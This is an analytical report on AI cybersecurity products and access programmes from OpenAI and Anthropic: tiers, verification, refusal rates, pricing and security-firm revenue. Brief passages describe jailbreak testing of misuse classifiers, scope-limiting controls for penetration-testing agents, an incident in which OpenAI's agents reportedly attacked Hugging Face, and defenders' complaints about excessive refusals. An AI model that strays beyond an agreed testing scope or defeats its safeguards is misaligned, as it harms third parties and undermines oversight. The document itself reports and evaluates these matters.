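| Daybreak Red Team | Agents that carry out penetration tests on web applications |
| Daybreak Defense Factory | A service that scans code and prepares patches on remote computers |
| Codex Security | A code-security agent that developers can run from their own tools |

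OpenAI's product page, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, describes most of these products but lists no prices. Only part of the company's $1 billion programme for defenders will subsidise access to them. The rest pays for training, technical support and partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

Codex Security starts much as Claude Security does. It reads a repository, writes a threat model the customer can edit, and looks for realistic ways to attack the software. It then tests likely flaws in an isolated environment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak uses Codex Security to identify risky attack paths* explains, and proposes fixes.

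Such a test of the wholesaler's website could use a private copy of the site with accounts for two invented shops. The agent would log in as the first shop and request the second's invoice. If the invoice appeared, that would confirm the flaw. The agent would then patch the copy and repeat the request, which should now be refused. This is stronger evidence than rereading the code. Anthropic's documentation describes its own check as a review by Claude and does not mention running the customer's software.

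Building the copy is the difficult part. OpenAI's in-house system for continuous repair, described in *The defender's window is closing*, needs isolated environments containing the right code, the components it relies on and the services it connects to. A young software company may already have similar environments, but a wholesaler whose ordering website depends on a 15-year-old stock system may spend more effort on the copy than on the patch.

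Codex Security can check a proposed change before developers accept it, run automatically alongside their other tests, or work through a backlog of reported flaws, as OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* explains. The last use may be the most helpful for companies that already have more reports than their staff can check. The Daybreak plug-in runs its scans and stores its findings on the customer's machine, while Defense Factory does the work remotely.

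Daybreak Red Team is more like hiring people to attack the website. One agent coordinates the test, others study the code and look for ways to attack it, and others then check the results, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). The agents can also recheck reports from other scanners and test whether a patch stops the attack. In November, OpenAI offered the product only to selected customers and kept a waiting list.

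A penetration-testing agent that strays from its target can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. OpenAI uses a system called Guardian to check that agents stay within the agreed limits, and it says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained its newest cyber model to respect the scope researchers set. These controls matter because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A buyer would reasonably ask how often the agents still try to exceed those limits.

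When OpenAI presented Red Team and Defense Factory on 12 November, Greg Brockman said companies would be only as secure as the leading model they used for defence and how they used it. That claim is too strong, given the NCSC's view that good basic practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted break-ins it had seen. Patching the wholesaler's old website component would have cost much less than buying a new AI product.

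### Selling through security firms

OpenAI also reaches customers through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which it started in June and expanded on 10 August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names large consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, specialist testers such as NCC Group, and technology firms including CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Approved partners can use Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red in their work for customers, but the customers don't get direct access to the models.

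For example, the wholesaler might pay a security firm to test its website once a year. The firm's staff could use an OpenAI model to search the site, check the invoice flaw themselves and send the wholesaler a report. OpenAI calls this a managed service. Alternatively, a partner can build the model into a product that the wholesaler already uses. The wholesaler would see an extra explanation or recommendation in that product, and might not know which model produced it.

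The partners use the models for more than searching code. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes how Proofpoint uses them to investigate security alerts and how Sophos uses them to verify that attackers could exploit a weakness. Cloudflare combines the models with records of live web traffic to decide which flaws need attention first. Those records may reveal that someone is attacking an invoice page today, which a tool that only reads code cannot detect.

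This wider range matters for the revenue forecasts because partners give OpenAI access to security spending that code scanners don't reach, without OpenAI building its own email filter or network monitor. But some of this business is at an early stage. Cisco, for example, is on OpenAI's list of uses but was still "validating" the models in its scanners.

In *Become a Daybreak partner*, OpenAI invites firms to "build, co-sell, and deliver" security products with it. Co-selling would give OpenAI help from sales teams that already know thousands of security chiefs. Firms apply to join, and OpenAI decides whether their plans are suitable, then helps those it accepts to build and test their products. Applying doesn't guarantee a place or access to a model.

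Anthropic also sells through other firms. Its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* recommends Claude Security alongside products and services from "trusted partners".

Buying directly suits companies with their own developers. They get the full details of each flaw, can start a repair right away and, with Claude Security, can see the cost of each day's use. The lab keeps all the revenue and hears directly from customers about what they need.

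A company with few technical staff will often do better with a partner, because somebody has to decide whether a finding is real and whether the patch is safe. But the company pays the partner's price and knows less about how the model was used. The lab shares the revenue and has a weaker relationship with the customer. If Anthropic's next model finds more flaws than OpenAI's, a security firm could switch suppliers, and the wholesaler might never notice.

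The partner route also reduces the number of organisations that can give instructions to a powerful hacking model. OpenAI says that safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on testing, records of use and human oversight. But relying on partners concentrates the risk, because an intruder who took over a partner's account might reach both the model and confidential information about many customers' weaknesses. This makes the partners' security more important.

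### A free scanner for open-source projects

Much of the software these customers rely on is open source and has no owner who could buy Claude Security. Anthropic itself searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and normally has people review the findings before it contacts the maintainers. On 8 October, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that skips this review for projects that ask to join.

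The reason was a backlog of unchecked findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months, of which its reviewers had checked only about 6,000. At 1,000 a month, checking the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new. A real flaw near the back of the queue could stay unfixed that long while attackers used similar models to look for it.

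Projects that join receive periodic scans and get each report as soon as the model produces it. For a project with several paid security engineers, an early warning is probably worth the occasional afternoon wasted on a false positive. A volunteer who maintains a program alone on weekends might prefer to wait for a report that somebody has checked.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It therefore does little for overwhelmed maintainers, although they can still receive reviewed reports through the slower process. Anthropic also favours established projects that many others depend on or that process data from untrusted sources, and it usually turns away new ones. Maintainers can apply by proposing a change to Anthropic's list of projects.

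Anthropic has also put $35 million in Claude credits towards organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, SecurityWeek reported. The credits can cover more AI work on a backlog, but not the time maintainers spend deciding whether to accept a patch.

OpenAI founded its own open-source programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. More than 30 projects, including Curl and the programming languages Python and Go, had agreed to take part by the time ITPro covered it. It aims to help projects turn security findings into fixes, the step maintainers have the most trouble with.

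### Missing error rates

Anthropic says on its product page that traditional scanners can have high false positive rates, but gives no false positive rate for Claude Security. OpenAI promises on its product page to find vulnerabilities faster, but does not say how many of its product's reports are wrong. Neither page cites an independent test comparing the product with an older scanner on the same code.

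The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms or Anthropic's own staff reviewed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. At those rates, if the wholesaler received 100 such reports, about nine would be false and another 28 would describe real flaws less serious than the model had rated them.

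That would be a good result for a security team used to scanners that raise many false alarms. But Claude Security searches private business software, which may differ greatly from well-known open-source projects, and some of the reviewers worked for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, Mboizi advised companies to treat the model's findings as leads rather than conclusions.

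The figure also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. Suppose the wholesaler's code contains 40 vulnerabilities and a scan reports 20, of which 18 are real. Ninety per cent of the findings are correct, but the scan missed 22 flaws, more than half the total. A company would be seriously mistaken to treat a short report as a sign that its code is safe.

Buyers also need to know how often a suggested patch breaks something or fails to remove the flaw. Anthropic warns customers that Claude can make mistakes and advises them to review its patches, but it gives no failure rate.

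A large buyer could measure some of this itself. It could take an old version of its private software, from before its staff fixed a dozen known flaws, and see how many of them each product reports. It should leave out the Git history, which might reveal the flaws. Private code is better for this test than a famous open-source program, whose flaws the model may have learned about during training. The test would also show what a scan costs. The wholesaler probably has neither the records nor the staff to do this, and would have to rely on its security firm or on what the labs publish.

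## Who is allowed to use the strongest hacking models

A penetration tester working for the food wholesaler may want an AI model to write an exploit and try it on the ordering website. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models refuse most such requests, so the tester would need trusted access to a less restricted model. In April 2026 the two companies disagreed about how many people should get this access, but by December their rules looked similar.

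### Two releases in April

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws.

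Anthropic wanted to give these organisations a head start on repairs. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model first.

OpenAI had started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and OpenAI invited selected teams to use more permissive models. In mid-April it added more tiers. The highest gave users access to the less restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

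Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* that OpenAI's scheme was open to thousands of individual practitioners and hundreds of corporate teams. Glasswing had about 50 members. But these figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a single Glasswing member such as Microsoft employs many security staff.

### One model, two names

OpenAI became more selective with its next cyber model, offering GPT-5.5-Cyber in May only to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic instead expanded access, adding 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

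When Anthropic announced that expansion, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards it now considered strong enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, so it may not have changed its mind suddenly, but outsiders had little time to check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

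Anthropic said its public model, Claude Fable 5, and its restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, were the same underlying model. Fable had classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, an older and weaker model answered instead. Approved Mythos users got the model without the cyber classifiers.

Anthropic made the classifiers cautious and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers everyone who used Fable, including people writing reports or building spreadsheets, so a security engineer would probably trigger them far more often.

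The split also means that anyone who gets past Fable's classifiers can use much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch an attacker first.

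The US government also helped decide who could use the models. Anthropic suspended access to both models soon after launch. The announcements listed in its *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, after the government approved the move and lifted export controls.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same model with different safeguards. On 6 October, Anthropic began accepting applications for three tiers of restricted access and started moving Glasswing's members into the highest tier.

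### The tiers in December 2026

Most programmers don't need special access. The wholesaler's developers can use a public model to review code, repair the invoice page and triage security alerts. In July, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's public Claude Opus 5 would look for flaws in source code but would not carry out penetration tests, write exploits or look for flaws in finished programs without their source code.

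The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and in OpenAI's help pages.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
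| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users each | High-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced security testing, including with specialised cyber models |
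| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

To apply for Defense Access, an individual shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration details and confirms that its staff log in with more than a password. Anthropic aims to answer applications in two days.

Applying for Red Team Access takes more work. A company must confirm that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and restricts what its systems can connect to. An in-house team must also provide evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but was taking longer in December because of high demand. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no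 deadline for deciding.

Many of these security requirements rely on the applicant's word, although Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register of accredited testers. A dishonest company could lie about its devices more easily than it could fake several years of public work.

OpenAI gives less detail about how it decides who gets access. It considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Individual users must also protect their accounts with a physical security key.

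Both companies prohibit some uses even for approved users. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. OpenAI bans testing any system without its owner's permission.

### How much more the restricted models will do

In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models. That month, OpenAI compared its tiers by testing how often each model would answer advanced requests, such as those about bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. The results are in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

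| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue made almost no difference on this test because OpenAI restricts its models in two ways. A separate system screens requests, and OpenAI trains the model itself to refuse some of them. Blue removed the screening, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused. OpenAI had to train a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to answer the requests that Sol refused.

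The test covered only the kinds of request that public models usually refuse, so it doesn't show how useful Blue is for ordinary defence. It also measured how often a model responded, not whether the responses worked. Still, a tester who needs working exploits would gain very little from Blue.

### How the companies watch approved users

Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people can review the flags. Anthropic says it logs each time a person looks at the data and does not train new models on it. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic does not keep their data.

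OpenAI also monitors use, and Daybreak approval does not include such an exemption. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can reduce a customer's use of the model, move the customer to a lower tier or end access. In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI might limit its permissive models where it could not see who was using them or why.

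These records can help detect an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. But they also contain descriptions of customers' weaknesses, which a bank may not want a supplier to keep. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". Anthropic is preparing a system that would let customers store the data on infrastructure they control while Anthropic's automated checks continue.

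Even with these records, a lab may be unable to tell whether the wholesaler agreed to a test of its website.

### Wide or narrow access

OpenAI argued in its April plan that attackers would not wait for defenders to get better tools. It said criminals can do serious damage with mid-tier models, so keeping the best models from most defenders would mainly hold back defenders, not criminals. It proposed stricter checks for more powerful models instead of a short list of approved partners.

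Apple and Microsoft can use Mythos to fix their own operating systems, but neither will ever look at the code behind the wholesaler's invoice page. The same is true of private software at many other companies. That software also needs to be searched for flaws, and a scheme with 50 members cannot do that.

Anthropic's best argument for giving the model to a few organisations first, such as Apple and the Linux developers, is that they can protect an enormous number of people by fixing their own software. This brings much of the benefit while few people can misuse the model. Access is also easier to widen than to undo, because a criminal who has used a model to write an exploit can keep the exploit after losing the account.

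The risk that criminals will gain access rises quickly as a company approves more users. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into criminal hands, independently of the others. The chance of this happening to at least one account in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but a company that approves thousands of users should expect some accounts to be misused and plan for it.

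OpenAI's supporters could answer that a stolen account matters less if criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. Edward Wu, who runs the security start-up Dropzone AI, told Williams in April that attackers would have comparable abilities within 12 to 18 months as open-weight models caught up. But Wu's forecast also supports a short period of narrow access, because early users can fix a lot of software in a year. Anthropic moved from Glasswing to its expanded application programme in six months, well within Wu's estimate.

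If safety were the only concern, I think the right choice would depend on timing. Narrow access made the most sense in the first few months, when makers of widely used software had many flaws to fix and few criminals had comparable tools. The case for wide access has grown since then, but its strength depends on how often approved users misuse the models, and the companies' published rules include no figures on that.

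In August, Anthropic proposed a way to avoid part of the dilemma. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it plans to build Mythos into security partners' products on the same terms as in Claude Security, where customers get results but cannot instruct the model. This works well for finding the invoice flaw, but not for a tester who needs to try an attack, study the result and try something else.

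### Where the companies now agree

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the labs as converging on "selective access". Both now offer a restricted public model, let individuals apply for access for defensive work, and reserve offensive testing for organisations. OpenAI had objected to limiting the strongest hacking models to a very small number of partners, but it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers.

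The companies have partly reversed positions on access for independent researchers. Anthropic's rules include Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, in every tier, so they allow an individual with Defense Access to use it for defensive work. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which require Daybreak Red, and individuals cannot apply for Red. However, Anthropic's product page still describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, so individuals may get less access in practice than the written rules allow.

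The US government's formal role in approving Specialized Access remains an important difference. It may reassure people who worry about attacks on power grids, but a foreign utility might hesitate to describe its most sensitive systems in an application that American officials will help review. OpenAI also works with governments, and in September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure.

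### Small organisations and start-ups

The wholesaler could probably get Defense Access but would struggle to qualify for Red Team Access, because it has no in-house testers and Anthropic tells companies that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. OpenAI acknowledged in April that many small hospitals, schools and water utilities could not run advanced cyber models themselves, and planned to reach these organisations through security companies and other intermediaries. That plan is sensible, but small organisations that cannot afford a security company may still not get access.

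Small testing firms without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still qualify for access by showing a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about their services and evidence of recent work. A new firm with one excellent tester would not meet these requirements, but public credit for discovering a recent vulnerability could be enough instead.

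Start-ups that sell security products have a different problem, because their supplier may also be their competitor. A start-up that wants to build a code scanner on Mythos must tell Anthropic, which sells its own scanner, what the product does, who uses it and how. The start-up also needs separate approval for each product.

Under the programme, Anthropic accepts applications for products that show customers only finished results, but not yet for products that let customers give Mythos instructions. This rule has a good safety reason, and Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, follows it too. But Anthropic decides when the rule changes and can prepare its own products in advance.

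Axios observed that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Security companies have started to advertise their access. Cycode announced that it had joined Anthropic's programme, and Elisity said it was the first company in its part of the market to announce joining. These announcements show that approval has marketing value, but not that the companies' products work better.

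### Access that disappeared in August

On 19 August, users of OpenAI's forum began reporting that they had lost Daybreak Blue without warning. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they had passed verification on 11 August and used the tools normally until the 19th. Another said they had been using them for more than a month.

OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify their identities again. Several users then reported that verifying again didn't work. One said that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the technical issue and told them to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Another user failed verification three times and could no longer start the process.

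OpenAI later wrote on a help page, "This was our error." It said it had fixed a problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It also said that reapplying did not guarantee approval. At that time, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check.

This wording leaves open whether OpenAI removed qualified people by mistake or found that its faulty process had approved people it should have rejected. The second explanation would make the removals more reasonable, though not the lack of warning. The forum posts come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how many users lost access or how many were professional researchers. But the posts and OpenAI's admission are good evidence that some users lost approved access through no fault they knew of and had no effective way to challenge the removal.

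Other users had trouble getting approved at all. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company said Anthropic had verified them instantly while OpenAI kept rejecting them. They applied to OpenAI as an individual but may have been approved by Anthropic through their employer, so the two checks may not have been comparable.

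A researcher whose access to a model is cut off halfway through an investigation could lose days of work. A security firm with a deadline for a customer's test might have to find another model or do the work by hand. Firms that depend on these models would be wise to keep a second supplier.

### Access rules as terms of business

Access also depends on what customers pay for. Anthropic's programme excludes users on its free plan, and Red Team Access requires either an Enterprise plan or a pay-per-use API account. In another forum thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user said OpenAI had removed their trusted access because their paid subscription ended, and that they failed the new identity check after resubscribing.

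Paid accounts have some safety value because payment details make users easier to trace. But a lapsed subscription is weak evidence that a researcher is untrustworthy, so tying access to an active subscription looks mainly commercial.

Both companies also restrict resale. OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak customers build their access into products for other people, and directs them to its partner programme instead. Anthropic requires firms to get separate approval and sign an additional agreement before they use their restricted access to serve customers. These rules stop an approved company from passing a hacking model to people the lab has not approved. They also let the labs choose which companies can compete to sell services based on these models, and on what terms.

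OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which limits its sales team's ability to promise large customers the strongest models.

Prices have fallen as access has widened. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 for every million tokens Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. A scan that reads 20 million tokens and writes one million would have cost $625 at the April price and now costs $200. That difference is trivial for a large company, which may find approval harder to get than the money, but $200 a scan could still be too much for a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

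## What buyers, security companies and share prices show

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest companies that sell mainly security, grew quickly in 2026 and attributed much of the demand to fear of AI hacking. That supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's belief that companies will pay for protection. But most of the publicly reported sales went to firms the labs would have to compete with, and investors had expected those firms to do badly.

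### February's fall in share prices

On Friday 20 February, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, an early version of its code scanner. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's shares closed almost 8% lower that day and that shares in Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, fell just over 8%. JFrog, which sells tools for storing and checking software components, lost nearly a quarter of its value. A fund that holds cybersecurity shares closed at its lowest price in over two years, according to Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*.

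The selling continued on Monday, when CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell about 11% and Fortinet and Okta fell about 6%, according to Fine Day Radio. CrowdStrike had already fallen about 8%, so its combined loss was about 18%.

These companies' shares fell even though hardly any customers could have switched to Anthropic's product, which was only a research preview, as Quinn noted in *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. If they see a one-in-five chance that an AI lab will eventually take half of a company's profits, its shares should fall by about 10% (0.2 × 0.5), even if no customer has left yet.

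Investors also seem to have sold without looking closely at what each company does. JFrog's products overlap with a code scanner like Claude Code Security, but Okta manages logins and Cloudflare handles live traffic, neither of which the tool did. Forrester called the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching, and CTech's *Cyber stocks plunge, but Anthropic’s security tool isn’t a killer app* argued that the threat to security firms was limited.

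The fall didn't last for the largest companies. By 4 December, CrowdStrike's shares had risen 133% since the start of the year, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026). MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks was up 86% by 18 November, though still 20.7% below its October peak. Its shares rose 10% that day, six days after OpenAI presented its new penetration-testing and code-repair products. They rose another 9% in evening trading after the company published its results.

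Like the February falls, these gains reflect expectations, so they are no better as evidence of sales. They also do not show that JFrog and other sellers of code tools recovered.

### What the security companies earned

Sales figures are better evidence. Security companies mostly sell subscriptions, so they report annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of their active subscriptions. "Net new" recurring revenue is the amount a company adds in a quarter after subtracting cancellations.

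| Company and quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, May to July | $1.47 billion | 26% | $333 million net new, up 51% |
| CrowdStrike, August to October | $1.58 billion | 28% | $419 million net new, up 58% |
| Palo Alto Networks, August to October | $3.44 billion | 39% | $9.73 billion in total for its newer products, up 66% |

The CrowdStrike figures come from *CrowdStrike's post-Mythos surge* (Vellante, 2026), *CrowdStrike Is 'Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer' For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026) and *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The Palo Alto figures come from *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (secwatch.observer, 2026), which summarizes the company's filing.

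George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told analysts in August that the business had grown "ever since Mythos". Vellante agreed, saying that the model's announcement in April alarmed company boards and that CrowdStrike was winning contracts as a result a quarter later.

The filings are good evidence of how much these companies sold, but weaker evidence of why. CrowdStrike also benefited from a flexible contract that lets customers add products easily, and from customers replacing several suppliers with one. Some of Palo Alto's 39% growth came from buying the identity-security company CyberArk for $25 billion earlier in 2026, because its latest quarter includes CyberArk's sales and the year-earlier quarter doesn't.

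Both chief executives also have a reason to emphasise the danger. Kurtz said in December that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracks now involve AI. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) presents this claim alongside results that suggest the company benefits from the danger.

Products that protect customers' own AI systems are growing quickly but remain small. Palo Alto's products reached nearly $170 million in recurring revenue from more than 1,000 customers within five quarters, according to *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026). CrowdStrike's passed $100 million in their first year, according to Kurtz, quoted by 24/7 Wall St. Each figure is less than 2% of the company's reported recurring revenue. Most of the new spending went to products these companies already sold to protect computers,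 networks and logins.

To meet SemiAnalysis's $50 billion forecast for 2027, the labs would have to earn more than twice as much as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto combined, within about a year. CrowdStrike has about $6.3 billion in recurring revenue, and Palo Alto expects revenue of about $14.5 billion in its current financial year.

### What security chiefs plan to buy

Surveys of corporate security chiefs consistently show AI as the top priority for new spending, but differ on how much new spending there will be. The research firm IANS interviewed 500 American security executives for a report published in September. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69% named AI as a focus for additional money, yet 55% had flat or shrinking budgets. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that overall spending rose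 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier.

A month later, *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reported much more optimism. Zhang and Colby work for a16z, which invests in technology start-ups, and surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 87% expected security spending to increase, and the seven most popular projects for 2027 all involved AI.

Both surveys could be right. IANS mostly measured current budgets, while a16z asked about plans, which finance departments often cut. The 87% also includes security chiefs who expect an increase of only 2%. In *Cyderes CEO*, Alspach (2026) reports on Chris Schueler, who runs the security services firm Cyderes. Schueler said that over three months he had asked every security chief he met how much extra money they had received to secure AI, and "not one" had received any. He asked only about protecting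 companies' own AI systems, and he would gain if those budgets grew.

Even a flat security budget can leave room for AI tools. IANS found that software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year. If a typical budget grew from $100 to $105 in that time, software spending would have risen 27%, from $29 to about $37, while all other spending fell slightly. Tool sellers can therefore grow much faster than security budgets, at least for a few years.

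Small buyers have tighter budgets. IANS put security budgets at about $1 million a year for companies with revenue of up to $100 million. If the food wholesaler is at the top of that range and its budget grows by 5%, it has an extra $50,000 to spend, and one AI product could use all of it.

Surveys about which suppliers will win are harder to interpret. The consultancy BCG and the research network GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March and found that the AI labs and the big security companies were the most widely used providers of AI security tools. Fewer than 40% of the chiefs used cloud providers or start-ups for these tools. The result is encouraging for the labs, but BCG counted users rather than dollars. A company with a $2,000 monthly OpenAI bill and a $5 million CrowdStrike contract would count as one user of each. BCG also said the labs' models mainly complement specialised security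 tools rather than replace them.

In a survey by the venture capital firm Felicis, by contrast, security chiefs most often expected start-ups to supply products for securing AI. Felicis has an obvious interest in that answer because it invests in start-ups. In *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) asked more than 300 professionals how their organisations secure AI now. They mostly used the general security tools they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud companies came next, and specialised AI-security products came last.

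Some buyers already use the labs' models for security work. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that his firm uses the models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, said continuous security monitoring had become worth the cost. Greze's example matters more for the size of the market because his company is buying something it previously went without.

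Another founder said that many of the flaws the models found were in older systems. Companies might therefore spend heavily on a one-off clean-up and then need the tools less. Spending probably wouldn't fall to its old level, because new code keeps bringing new flaws. Even so, very high spending in 2027 might be a poor guide to spending in 2030. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, expects the large volume of patches to continue for at least another 18 months.

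### Which work a model can take over

The labs' share of this spending depends on how much of security work is reading and reasoning. A model can do most of the work of finding the flaw in the wholesaler's invoice page, but other security jobs need something the model doesn't have.

| Security work for the wholesaler | How much can a model do? | What else does the job need? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code and drafting patches | Most of it | A developer to approve and install the patch |
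| Testing the website for weaknesses | A growing share | Permission, and someone to answer for any damage |
| Sorting through security alerts | Much of it | Records from the wholesaler's machines |
| Noticing a suspicious login at three in the morning | Only part | Sensors on the servers and a record of normal use |
| Blocking an attack on the website | Only part | Equipment that the web traffic passes through |
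| Responding overnight | Only part | Staff with authority to disconnect machines |
| Paying for a failure | None | A company that accepts liability in a contract |

A sensor is a small program on each computer that records what other programs do and can stop them. A model could easily recognise that a login from the web server to the accounts server is strange, but only if a sensor reports the login. A lab entering this business would also be responsible for sensors on thousands of machines, and would risk a failure like the one in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

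Handling a customer's network traffic is valuable for similar reasons. Arora said that makers were disclosing critical flaws at nearly seven times last year's monthly average, faster than companies could fix them. He suggested that rushed patching had contributed to recent outages, though he didn't say which ones. Palo Alto sells "virtual patching", which blocks attempts to exploit a flaw while the customer prepares the real fix. For the wholesaler, this could be a filter that blocks a known attack on its old website component until staff can safely take the site offline. As AI finds more flaws, demand for this kind of filter grows, and the company that already handles the traffic is best placed to sell it.

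Customers' data gives established firms another advantage. CrowdStrike's sensors record trillions of events a day. On 23 November, the company announced that it would buy Zscaler, whose network processes more than 750 billion transactions a day, for about $43.9 billion. CrowdStrike plans to train its own security models on both companies' data. Regulators still have to approve the purchase. The price gives some idea of what it could cost a lab to buy a similar position.

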